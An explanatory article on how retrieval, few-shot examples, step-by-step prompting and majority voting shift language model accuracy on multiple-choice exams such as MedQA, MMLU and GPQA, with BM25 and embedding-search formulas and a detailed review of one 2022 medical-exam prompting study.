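# How retrieval, few-shot examples and step-by-step prompts change language model scores on multiple-choice exams

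## How a language model sits a multiple-choice exam

A large language model is a computer program that uses patterns in a very large body of text to estimate how a given piece of text is likely to continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers test the models on exams written for people, such as medical licensing exams and graduate science questions, and count the correct answers. Multiple-choice exams work well for this because software can mark them against an answer key. A set of questions with a fixed answer key is called a benchmark, and the share of questions answered correctly is called the accuracy.

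The accuracy depends on more than the model. Whoever runs the test, the evaluator, decides what text to put around the question, whether to add solved examples or reference material, how many attempts to allow, which tools to make available and how to read the output. Elicitation is the word for all of this together: everything an evaluator does to get answers from a fixed model. "Fixed" means that the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout. Two elicitations can put the same model several percentage points apart on the same exam. (A percentage point is the absolute difference between two accuracies. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points, and 25% in relative terms.)

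### From a question to a letter

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as one that estimates a probability distribution over text. The model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the passage is complete. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the random draw picks less likely tokens.

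This procedure is not specific to exams, so the evaluator has to write the question and its options as a prompt, a text that an answer would naturally continue. The evaluator then needs a rule, called answer extraction, that turns the model's output into a choice such as A, B, C or D.

Some evaluators read the answer from the model's token probabilities, without having it write anything. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, ended every prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability. Others let the model write freely and search the output for a letter. Kojima and colleagues took the first capital letter after a closing phrase. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects their results, gives no credit on one of its science exams unless the output contains "Answer:"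 and a letter, even if the right option appears in some other form.

### The exams

Benchmarks are usually divided into sets of questions. Researchers use the training set to train models, and they often take solved examples for prompts from it. They use the development (or validation) set to try out settings and the test set to measure the final score.

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part, MedQA-USMLE, is named after the United States Medical Licensing Examination and has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them in the test set. Many describe a patient at length and then ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. To stay within fair-use law, the team deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so blind guessing scores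 25%. They also collected 18 medical textbooks for a system to search. Two medical experts checked 100 development questions and found enough evidence in the books to answer 88 of them.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 four-option questions, averaging about 13 words each, from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. The test set (6,150 questions) and the development set (4,183) come from two different entrance exams, and published scores may refer to either set.

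*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is closer to a reading test. Each question is the title of a research article, and the model is given the article's abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. Uniform guessing would score 33%, but always answering "yes" scores 55.2%, which is the more useful baseline. Some evaluators withhold the abstract so that the system has to find its own evidence. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) marks this variant with an asterisk.

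The other exams cover more than medicine. MMLU, the benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They removed questions that most of eight small models could answer, added college-level problems and used GPT-4-Turbo to write more wrong options. Reviewers then removed faulty options, which left 83% of the questions with ten options and an average of 9.47 options per question.

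Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's questions to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with web access and more than half an hour per question scored only 34%. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

| Exam | Scored questions | Options | Score from guessing |
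|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 1,273 | 4 | 25% |
| MedMCQA | 6,150 test; 4,183 development | 4 | 25% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | yes, no, maybe | 33%; always "yes" gives 55.2% |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 4 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | mostly 10 | about 11% |
| GPQA | 448 | 4 | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% |

Leading models now score near the ceiling on several of these exams. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as clearly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) calls the original MMLU too easy for the strongest models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) say that an older suite of medical benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, is mostly saturated. Although many of the 61 models they tested were small, the average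 score was 78% on MedQA, compared with 66% on MedMCQA.

The highest score a model can reach in practice may also be below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. The reviewers for MMLU-Pro found 350 wrong answers among the MMLU questions they checked. A better prompt can do little to raise a score that is already near the top, so results from older and smaller models are still useful for showing what prompting does.

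### One question, four prompts

*Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022) gives simple templates for the main kinds of exam prompt. The table shows an invented question, whose answer is B, in prompts modelled on those templates.

| Form | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Direct | Question: A sailor without fresh food for months has bleeding gums. Which nutrient is lacking? (A) Iron (B) Vitamin C (C) Iodine (D) Vitamin D. Answer: among A through D, the answer is |
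| Step-by-step | Question: A sailor without fresh food for months has bleeding gums. Which nutrient is lacking? (A) Iron (B) Vitamin C (C) Iodine (D) Vitamin D. Answer: Let's think step by step |
| With a retrieved passage | Context: Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C. Its signs include bleeding gums and easy bruising. Question: A sailor without fresh food for months has bleeding gums. Which nutrient is lacking? (A) Iron (B) Vitamin C (C) Iodine (D) Vitamin D. Answer: among A through D, the answer is |
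| With one few-shot example | Question: A child who rarely sees sunlight has soft, bowed bones. Which nutrient is lacking? (A) Iron (B) Vitamin C (C) Iodine (D) Vitamin D. Answer: among A through D, the answer is D. Question: A sailor without fresh food for months has bleeding gums. Which nutrient is lacking? (A) Iron (B) Vitamin C (C) Iodine (D) Vitamin D. Answer: among A through D, the answer is |

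With a direct prompt, the model answers without first writing out any reasoning. The direct prompt in the table ends mid-sentence, where the most likely next token is a letter. With a step-by-step prompt, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In this template, the evaluator then sends a second prompt containing the question, the model's reasoning and the words "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is", and takes the letter that follows as the answer.

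A retrieved passage is reference text that the evaluator finds by searching with the test question and adds to the prompt. The search may use BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, or an embedding search, which compares texts as lists of numbers. An open-book score is accuracy with outside text supplied at test time, and a closed-book score is accuracy without it. PubMedQA is hard to classify this way because its standard form includes a research abstract as part of each question.

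A few-shot example is a solved question that comes before the test question in the prompt. It shows the model the kind of task and the answer format, and here it happens to list the same options. A few-shot prompt has a small number of these examples, and a zero-shot prompt has none. The evaluator can use the same examples for every question, draw them at random, or search a pool of solved questions for ones that resemble the test question. Examples found by search are called retrieved examples and, unlike retrieved passages, come with answers to other exam questions.

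Evaluators often combine these forms. A single prompt can hold a retrieved passage and five solved examples, each with its reasoning written out.

All of these practices date from 2020 to 2022. Before then, the usual method was fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could perform many tasks from an instruction and a few examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as the model could take in at once.

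In the same month, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected a text-writing model to a search over 21 million short Wikipedia passages. They trained the writing model and part of the search system together. Many later exam studies use the name "retrieval-augmented generation" but skip this training and paste the passages into an existing model's prompt.

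Step-by-step prompting began as a kind of few-shot prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and large models given these examples produced their own working. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step."

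A further choice is how many times to ask the model each question. With random sampling, the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different letter on each attempt. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought per question and took a majority vote, keeping the most frequent final answer. Five attempts at the sailor question that gave B, D, B, B and A would count as one answer, B. The method relies on the idea that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. Voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time, and generating forty samples takes roughly forty times as much computation as generating one.

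### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The same prompt can work differently on different kinds of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so if it is given an exam question with nothing else, it may well write a second question, because exam papers list one question after another. This is one reason early evaluators relied on solved examples and half-finished sentences.

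An instruction-tuned model has been trained further, often on human ratings of its responses, to follow requests. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that training on human feedback particularly improves zero-shot performance. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, was the main subject of the first experiments by Liévin and colleagues. Epoch AI tests only chat or instruction-tuned versions of models, not base models.

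A reasoning model is trained to reason at length before it answers, even if the prompt does not tell it to. This makes the distinction between direct and step-by-step prompts less clear, since the model may work through many steps when asked for only a single letter. Developers often let the user set the amount of reasoning, and the setting then becomes part of the elicitation. Warner and colleagues list gpt-oss 120b twice in their results, at medium and high effort, with a different score for each.

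### What a score leaves unstated

It helps to write an accuracy with everything it depends on:

Acc(M, B, E) = (questions in B for which the extracted answer matches the key) ÷ (all questions in B)

Let Acc(M, B, E) be the accuracy of model M on benchmark B with elicitation E. To measure the effect of a prompt, an evaluator holds M and B fixed and calculates Acc(M, B, E₂) − Acc(M, B, E₁). To compare two models, the evaluator holds B and E fixed. Published tables often list only M and B, so readers cannot tell whether a gap between two models comes from the models or from the way each was tested.

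Even a full description of E does not show whether the model had already seen the questions. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers reach a model through its training data, the pool of solved examples, the search corpus or the web. These exams are at risk because MedQA and MMLU both contain questions that were freely available online. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in their filter left some in, and they did not retrain the model because it would have cost too much.

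Missing details about evaluation settings can make a published score impossible to reconcile with a later one. The published score on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%. Epoch AI ran the same exam 16 times, with a zero-shot step-by-step prompt and the default temperature, and obtained a mean of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because those who publish scores often do not report the prompt and temperature they used.

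## How BM25 and embedding search choose text for a prompt

A search program selects the passages or solved examples that go into a prompt from a collection that may hold a few thousand texts or billions. It scores each text by how well it matches a query, usually the test question, and returns the k texts with the highest scores. The evaluator sets k.

BM25 and embedding search retrieve passages and examples in the same way, except that they search different collections. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), for instance, uses both methods to search a pool of solved examples, with the same formulas that other studies use to search passages.

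### The BM25 formula

BM25 (BM is short for "best matching") comes from Okapi, a search system at City University in London. It treats a text as a bag of words, so the number of times a word occurs matters and its position does not. Several versions are in use. The one below appears in *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), which used it to look up items from shop receipts:

score(Q, D) = sum over the words w in Q of IDF(w) × f(w, D) × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f(w, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| ÷ avgdl)]

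IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n(w) + 0.5) ÷ (n(w) + 0.5))

Q is the query and D is one text in the collection. N is the number of texts in the collection, n(w) is the number that contain the word w, and f(w, D) is the number of times w occurs in D. |D| is the length of D in words, and avgdl is the average text length in the collection. The evaluator sets k₁ and b.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is across texts. It is high for a word found in only a few texts and close to zero for one found in nearly every text, because a word that common does little to distinguish one text from another.

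The constant k₁ controls saturation, the effect by which each repeat of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k₁ = 1.2 and a text of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.38, three by 1.57 and ten by 1.96. The multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs.

The constant b corrects for length, since a long text is more likely to contain any given word by chance. With b = 0.75, BM25 multiplies the IDF of a word that occurs once by 0.71 in a text twice the average length, by 1 in a text of average length, and by 1.26 in a text half the average length. Setting b to 0 turns the correction off.

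The values 1.2 and 0.75 are common, but Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, tuned both constants on development questions and chose 0.9 and 0.4. Some versions of the formula leave out the factor (k₁ + 1). This changes every score in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same.

### A rare word against a common one

Suppose BM25, with k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, searches a collection of 1,000 texts of equal length. The query contains a rare word and a common word, and one of the texts contains both.

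| | Texts containing the word | IDF | Occurrences in this text | Multiplier | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 10 | 4.56 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.56 |
| Common word | 500 | 0.69 | 3 | 1.57 | 1.09 |

One occurrence of the rare word adds about four times as much as three occurrences of the common word. More repeats of the common word could not make up the difference, because it can never add more than about 1.52.

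Several common words together can still outweigh a rare one, because the score is a sum over the whole query. Five different common words, each occurring three times, add 5.45 to the score. Exams such as MedQA use clinical vignettes, which are long patient descriptions. A MedQA question averages about 117 words, according to Liévin and colleagues. Many of those words (patient, history, examination, blood, pressure) occur throughout medical writing, and the finding that settles the diagnosis may take up only one or two. A passage about another patient with a similar work-up can therefore outscore a passage about the right disease.

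*Revisiting Sparse Retrieval for Few-shot Entity Linking* (2023) provides similar evidence from outside medicine. It used BM25 to match a name in a text to the entry for the thing it refers to. Searching with the name and selected keywords from the surrounding text worked best, followed by the name alone, then the name with all of the surrounding text. For a vignette, the equivalent would be to search with the key findings instead of the whole case.

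Because BM25 ignores word order, "no fever" in a vignette matches passages about fever just as well as "fever" does. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) shuffled the words of each question and found that BM25's results did not change.

### Embedding search

An embedding search compares meanings instead of words, or at least tries to. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder so that related texts get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they have no words in common. A usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

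cosine(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

The dot product q · p multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. If a question has the vector (3, 4) and two passages have the vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3), the first passage has a cosine of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 with the question and the second has a cosine of 0, so the search ranks the first one higher. The k texts with the highest scores are the question's k nearest neighbours.

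Real vectors are much longer. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers per text and ranked passages by the dot product alone, which in their tests worked better than the cosine. Their system, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), has one encoder for questions and another for passages. They trained both on questions paired with a passage that answers them, by minimising this quantity:

loss = −log [e^sim(q, p⁺) ÷ (e^sim(q, p⁺) + sum of e^sim(q, p⁻))]

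Here sim is the dot product, p⁺ is the right passage and each p⁻ is a wrong one. The loss falls as the right passage's score rises above the others. For each question, the team added one wrong passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. This raised the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%. Presumably such passages force the encoders to learn something beyond shared words.

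An encoder's similarity scores depend on how it was trained. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested three encoders in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. One had been trained to place related research articles close together instead of matching queries to articles. It gave the weakest results, which the team attributed to the mismatch between its training and the search task. The same concern applies to retrieving examples, where the aim is to find a similar question rather than a text that answers it.

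Embedding search takes more preparation than BM25. For 21 million Wikipedia passages, Karpukhin and colleagues needed about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to compute the vectors and 8.5 hours to build the index. A BM25 index took about 30 minutes. After that preparation, embedding search needed only one new vector per question, and searching was fast.

The full vectors for a very large collection can take up too much memory to search directly. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a collection of 1.9 billion passages whose full vectors would fill more than five terabytes. They first search compressed vectors, which fit in 456 gigabytes, to get a rough shortlist. A stronger encoder then scores the shortlisted passages exactly.

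### What each method misses

Karpukhin and colleagues give an example where word matching fails. The question is "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", and the passage that answers it names the actor who played the villain Sauron. "Bad guy" adds nothing to the passage's BM25 score because the passage uses "villain" instead, but an encoder can give the two terms similar vectors. Medical writing has many such pairs, including "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

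Embedding search can struggle with rare names, which BM25 handles well. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested BM25 and DPR, an embedding retriever, on simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" BM25 had a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 75.3% of birthplace questions, compared with 25.4% for DPR. DPR did much better on well-known people than on obscure ones. An obscure name helps BM25 because it occurs in few passages besides the right one, which gives it a high IDF.

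DPR's weakness came largely from its training. After further training on birthplace questions about other people, it reached 73.9%. *Are We There Yet?* (2022) also reports that carefully designed embedding encoders beat word-matching methods such as BM25 on almost every measure in its test case.

In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a language model add likely search terms to each document and query, and discarded terms that were too common to be useful. A single BM25 search then scored higher on average across ten retrieval benchmarks than the embedding searches they compared it with. This result supports BM25 with a language model's help, whereas most exam studies use plain BM25.

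Evaluators can also combine the two methods. Karpukhin and colleagues added the BM25 score to 1.1 times the DPR score, which helped on some sets of questions and hurt on others. Xiong and colleagues merged the ranked lists from several searches, moving up texts that were near the top of more than one list.

### Length, number and order

Long documents must be split into passages so that a search can return a useful part of them. Karpukhin and colleagues used 100-word passages and found that fixed lengths worked better than natural paragraphs. Lyu and colleagues used 256-word passages. Xiong and colleagues split textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters but kept research abstracts whole. Shorter passages bring less irrelevant text into the prompt but may separate a fact from the context that explains it.

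When an article is split into passages, some passages may not name its topic. The tenth paragraph of an article on scurvy, for example, may never use the word "scurvy". Karpukhin and colleagues therefore put the article's title in front of every passage. Liévin and colleagues stored the title with each passage and let their 100-word passages overlap, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one could appear whole in the next.

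The number of passages retrieved per question varies widely. Lyu and colleagues gave the model 3 or 10, while Xiong and colleagues used 32 by default and tried from 1 to 64. Adding passages makes it more likely that a useful one is included, but it also adds more distracting ones. The model's context length also limits the number. In the combined collection that Xiong and colleagues used, 32 passages of average length come to about 7,000 tokens, and three of their six models accepted only 4,096 or fewer.

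The order of retrieved passages can matter because models do not use all parts of a long prompt equally well. Xiong and colleagues took questions with known supporting text and grouped them by where that text appeared among the retrieved passages. Accuracy was lowest when it was in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". But the search determined the positions, so questions with the supporting text in the middle may also have differed in other ways. Moving the same text to different positions would be a cleaner test.

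Lyu and colleagues put the passages in reverse order of rank, with the highest-ranked one closest to the question. When a prompt also had few-shot examples, they put those between the passages and the question.

### Searching with or without the answer options

A multiple-choice question comes with its options, and the evaluator has to decide whether to include them in the query. Liévin and colleagues did. They searched Wikipedia with a composite score for a question q, one answer option a and a passage d:

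score(q, a, d) = 1 × BM25(q, text of d) + 1 × BM25(a, text of d) + 0.5 × BM25(a, title of d)

They chose the weights by looking at the passages retrieved for a few questions. Since BM25 adds up the contributions of separate words, the first two parts amount to one search for the question followed by the option. The third part raises the scores of passages from an article whose title matches the option. In the question about the sailor with bleeding gums, the search for the option "Vitamin C" would favour passages from the article on vitamin C.

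The drawback is that a passage scores higher for naming an option even if the option is wrong. Suppose that, in a collection of 1,000 equally long passages, the correct answer is a rare disease named in 2 passages and a wrong option is a common disease named in 50. If each name occurs once in a passage, the rare name adds 5.99 to the passage's score and the common name adds 2.99. When a single query contains both names and the passages match the rest of the question about equally well, the two passages on the rare disease rank first and passages on the common disease fill the rest of the top ten. The prompt then contains eight passages about the wrong answer and two about the right one.

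Searching separately for each option, as the composite score allows, does not fully remove the imbalance. The search can choose from 50 passages on the common disease, one of which is likely to resemble the patient's case closely, but from only two on the rare disease. The title part of the score adds to the imbalance because it gives every passage from a long article the same credit, including those on the history of the disease. To avoid a related bias, Yang and colleagues instruct their language model not to guess the answer when it adds search terms to a factual question, because a guessed name would bias the search towards a single candidate.

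MIRAGE, the benchmark that Xiong and colleagues built from 7,663 questions in five medical datasets, leaves the answer options out of the search query and gives them to the model only when it answers. Xiong and colleagues excluded the options because people with a medical question do not usually have a list of four possible answers, one of which is sure to be right. They cite a study by Liévin and colleagues that included the options in the search.

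Leaving the options out of the search query can also make retrieval worse, depending on the exam. A MedQA vignette usually contains plenty of detail to search with. A MedMCQA question is usually much shorter, and if it asks which of the following statements about a drug is false, most of the information useful for the search is in the options.

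## One medical exam under many prompts, 2022

Retrieved passages, solved examples, step-by-step instructions and voting can each change an exam score, and the effect of one may depend on which others the evaluator uses. Liévin and colleagues tried all four on MedQA with a small set of fixed models, so a single set of results shows some of these dependencies.

The scores are out of date. The team's best result on MedQA was 62.5%, whereas *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes newer models' accuracy on the exam as near-perfect. But the models of 2022 got about half of the questions right, so their scores had room to rise or fall when the prompt changed.

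The work came out in three versions. The first, in July 2022, tested InstructGPT without solved examples. The second, in December 2022, added Codex, prompts with five solved examples, and voting over many samples. The third, in September 2023, added models with downloadable weights, including Llama 2. The journal *Patterns* published the article in March 2024.

### Models, questions and prompts

OpenAI made both InstructGPT and Codex, and the versions in the main experiments had 175 billion weights. OpenAI trained Codex on ordinary text and computer code, then trained it further on human feedback to make this version of InstructGPT. Codex therefore behaved much like a base model, while InstructGPT was instruction-tuned.

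Researchers can no longer rerun the OpenAI part of the study. This InstructGPT model was due to shut down on 4 January 2024, two months before the journal article appeared, according to a customer notice reproduced on OpenAI's user forum under the title *PSA*. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* gave 14 June 2024 as the retirement date for both models on the company's cloud service. The Llama 2 results are easier to check because researchers can run that model on their own machines.

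The team used all 1,273 MedQA test questions, so one percentage point is about 13 questions. They also used 1,000 development questions from MedMCQA and the 500 PubMedQA test questions, each with its research abstract.

The direct and step-by-step prompts followed the templates shown earlier with the sailor question. For InstructGPT, the team chose five wordings of the step-by-step instruction from 30 candidates. One was "Let's think step by step", and the others were medical variants, such as telling the model to derive the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms).

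For few-shot prompts, the team filled in the same templates with known answers, adding written explanations in the step-by-step version. MedQA has no explanations, so they borrowed five human-written ones from the medical licensing questions in MMLU. The explanations averaged about 42 words, much shorter than a typical MedQA question. The team used the same five examples for every test question instead of searching for similar ones.

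Retrieved passages came from Wikipedia, through the composite BM25 score described in the previous section.

Unless they were taking a vote, the team used greedy decoding and one answer per question. For the Codex votes, they sampled 100 chains of thought per question at a temperature of 0.5, which comes to 127,300 chains for MedQA alone. OpenAI was offering Codex free of charge in a private trial at the time. The share of samples that gave an answer served as an estimate of its probability:

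p(answer | prompt) ≈ (number of samples that gave the answer) ÷ (number of samples)

An answer's share of the votes also indicated how likely it was to be right. On MedQA and MedMCQA, Codex was close to well calibrated, meaning that answers with about 70% of the votes were right about 70% of the time. Calibration was worse on PubMedQA.

### The MedQA scores

| Model | Prompt | Without passages | With BM25 passages |
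|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Direct, zero-shot | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Codex | Step-by-step, zero-shot | 52.9% | 47.2% |
| Codex | Direct, five examples | 56.6% | not tested |
| Codex | Step-by-step, five examples | 56.2% | not tested |
| Codex | Step-by-step, five examples, vote over 100 samples | 60.2% | not tested |
| InstructGPT | Direct, zero-shot | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| InstructGPT | Step-by-step, zero-shot, mean of five wordings | 46.1% | 46.4% |
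| InstructGPT | Vote over six zero-shot prompts | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| InstructGPT | Vote over twelve zero-shot prompts, six of them with passages | – | 53.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Direct, zero-shot | 43.4% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | Step-by-step, five examples | 57.4% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | Step-by-step, five examples, vote over 50 samples | 62.5% | not tested |

The team put the human passing score at 60% and the expert score at 87%. A 0.2-point margin above passing amounts to two or three questions. The comparison with human candidates is also inexact, because MedQA leaves out one of the wrong options those candidates had to consider.

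In 2022 the best fine-tuned model of the older BERT type scored 44.6% on MedQA, and a larger fine-tuned model, PubMedGPT, scored 50.3%. InstructGPT beat the BERT-type model with a plain direct prompt, and Codex beat both fine-tuned models, although neither InstructGPT nor Codex had been trained on the exam's training questions.

Codex's score went from 52.5% with a zero-shot direct prompt to 60.2% in three steps. Adding five examples raised it by 4.1 points, also asking for reasoning lowered it by 0.4, and voting over 100 reasoning chains raised it by 4.0. The 0.4-point drop is too small to be meaningful, because another table in the same article lists the zero-shot direct score as 52.1%, a discrepancy of the same size.

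The reasoning probably helped by making the vote useful. When a model answers directly, each sample draws a letter from the same probabilities, so the most frequent letter will nearly always be the one that greedy decoding would have picked. This fits the team's results for Vicuna 1.5 13B, an instruction-tuned relative of Llama, where a vote over 100 direct answers scored 41.7%, compared with 41.6% for a single greedy answer. With step-by-step prompts, the samples can follow different lines of reasoning, so the most frequent answer can differ from the greedy one.

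Voting over chains of thought raised Llama 2 13B's score from 40.0% to 46.7% but lowered Vicuna 1.5 13B's from 50.8% to 50.4%.

For InstructGPT, the vote instead combined greedy answers to different prompts, one direct and five step-by-step. Voting over six prompts without passages gave 50.0%, and adding the same six with passages gave 53.1%. Some of that increase may come from having twelve votes instead of six. A vote over twelve prompts without passages would have separated the effect of the extra votes from that of the passages.

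### Model rankings that depend on the prompt

Llama 2 70B scored 9.1 points below Codex with a zero-shot direct prompt, but 1.2 points above it with five examples and step-by-step reasoning. Codex therefore looks much better than Llama 2 if only the direct prompt is tested, and about equal if only the longer prompt is. Guanaco, another downloadable model, shows a smaller reversal between two of its sizes. The 33-billion-weight version beat the 65-billion-weight version on the direct prompt, 42.9% to 40.8%, but lost on the longer one, 48.0% to 49.9%.

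Llama 2 scored 14 points higher with five examples and a request for reasoning than with no examples and a request for a direct answer. Because both changed at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The team tested the two changes separately on Codex, and the examples made nearly all of the difference. That may also be true of Llama 2, but the published scores are not enough to confirm it.

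The gain also depended on the model, since examples and reasoning can only help a model that already has some relevant ability. The same prompt change added 8.0 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.9 for Llama 2 13B, but Falcon 7B, which was at the level of guessing, scored 1.3 points lower.

Further training can also weaken the effect. On the direct prompt, Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 42.3%, close to the base version's 43.4%. With five examples and reasoning, the base version rose to 57.4% and the chat version only to 43.4%. Liévin and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models may lose some of their ability to learn from examples in the prompt. In their tests of the 13-billion-parameter models, however, the chat version scored higher than the base version on the longer prompt, 44.5% compared with 40.0%.

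### When passages helped and when they hurt

Adding reference passages to InstructGPT's direct prompt raised its MedQA score by 1.3 points, or about 17 questions. This is a small effect, since shuffling the answer options changed one of the model's step-by-step scores by 1.8 points. On MedMCQA the score rose more, from 44.0% to 46.7%. This may be because MedMCQA questions tend to test knowledge of a fact, while MedQA questions more often require a judgement about a case.

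The same kind of passages did nothing for Codex's direct prompt and cost its step-by-step prompt 5.7 points, or about 73 questions. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one choice depends on another. Its size is the effect of passages with the step-by-step prompt minus their effect with the direct prompt:

Codex: (47.2 − 52.9) − (52.5 − 52.5) = −5.7 points

InstructGPT: (46.4 − 46.1) − (47.3 − 46.0) = −1.0 point

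The interaction is small enough to be chance for InstructGPT but harder to attribute to chance for Codex, and the way Codex wrote may be part of the explanation. Liévin and colleagues printed two of its zero-shot chains, picked at random. In both, Codex restated details of the case, repeated the same material over and over, and ended with the letter D, which was right for one question and wrong for the other. Wikipedia passages may have given Codex more text to copy and digress into, though this is a guess. Repetition alone did not ruin the score, since Codex reached 52.9% without passages.

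According to the team, adding five examples let Codex avoid this weakness. The explanations in them showed it what a short chain of reasoning looks like and where to stop. On MedQA the step-by-step score rose by 3.3 points, slightly less than the gain for the direct prompt, so part of the benefit must have come from something other than better reasoning.

The team did not test five examples and passages together, though they called the combination a promising direction for research. If the separate effects simply added up, Codex's step-by-step prompt would score 50.5% with both (47.2% with passages alone, plus 3.3 points from the examples). If the passages did harm mainly by triggering bad zero-shot reasoning, the examples might remove that harm, and the score could rise above the 56.2% reached with examples alone. The team also did not test passages with any of the downloadable models.

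### The same instruction on other exams

The effect of asking InstructGPT to reason varied widely between exams. Averaged over the five wordings, the step-by-step prompt left the MedQA score almost unchanged, lowered the MedMCQA score from 44.0% to 40.4%, and lowered the PubMedQA score from 73.2% to about 60%. That last drop removed about three-quarters of the model's lead over the 55.2% scored by always answering "yes".

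In PubMedQA the abstract already contains the evidence, which might explain why written reasoning did not help, but not why the score fell so far. A vote over one direct and five step-by-step prompts reached 70.4%, still below the direct prompt alone, because the five weaker prompts could outvote the strongest one.

Step-by-step reasoning can still work on this exam. With five examples and a vote over 100 reasoning chains, Codex scored 78.2%, about the same as the 78.0% human score that Liévin and colleagues used for comparison. Its score on MedMCQA with the same method is less certain, because the journal article gives 62.7% in the abstract and 59.7% in the main results table.

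Even on MedQA, the effect of replacing a zero-shot direct prompt with "Let's think step by step" depended on the model. InstructGPT gained 1.1 points and Codex gained 0.4. An earlier GPT-3 model without the code training gained 3.0 points, from 37.2% to 40.2%, while a much smaller one lost 2.3 points and fell almost exactly to the guessing rate.

### An expert reads the reasoning

Accuracy cannot show why a model got a question wrong, so Christoffer Hother, a co-author and medical expert at Copenhagen University Hospital, read 50 chains of thought that InstructGPT had written for MedQA questions. Hother marked whether each chain contained at least one example of each of the following: good and bad reasoning, good and bad recall of medical knowledge, and good and bad reading of the question. A chain could contain both good and bad examples of the same skill.

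| Found at least once | 16 chains with a right answer | 34 chains with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 |
| Correct reading of the question | 16 | 29 |
| Reasoning error | 2 | 29 |
| Wrong or missing knowledge | 4 | 25 |
| Misreading of the question | 1 | 17 |

Of the chains that ended in a wrong answer, 86% contained a reasoning error (the team's rounding of 29 out of 34), 74% showed wrong or missing knowledge, and half contained a misreading. In 47% of the wrong-answer chains, the model never narrowed the options down to one and had to pick a letter anyway.

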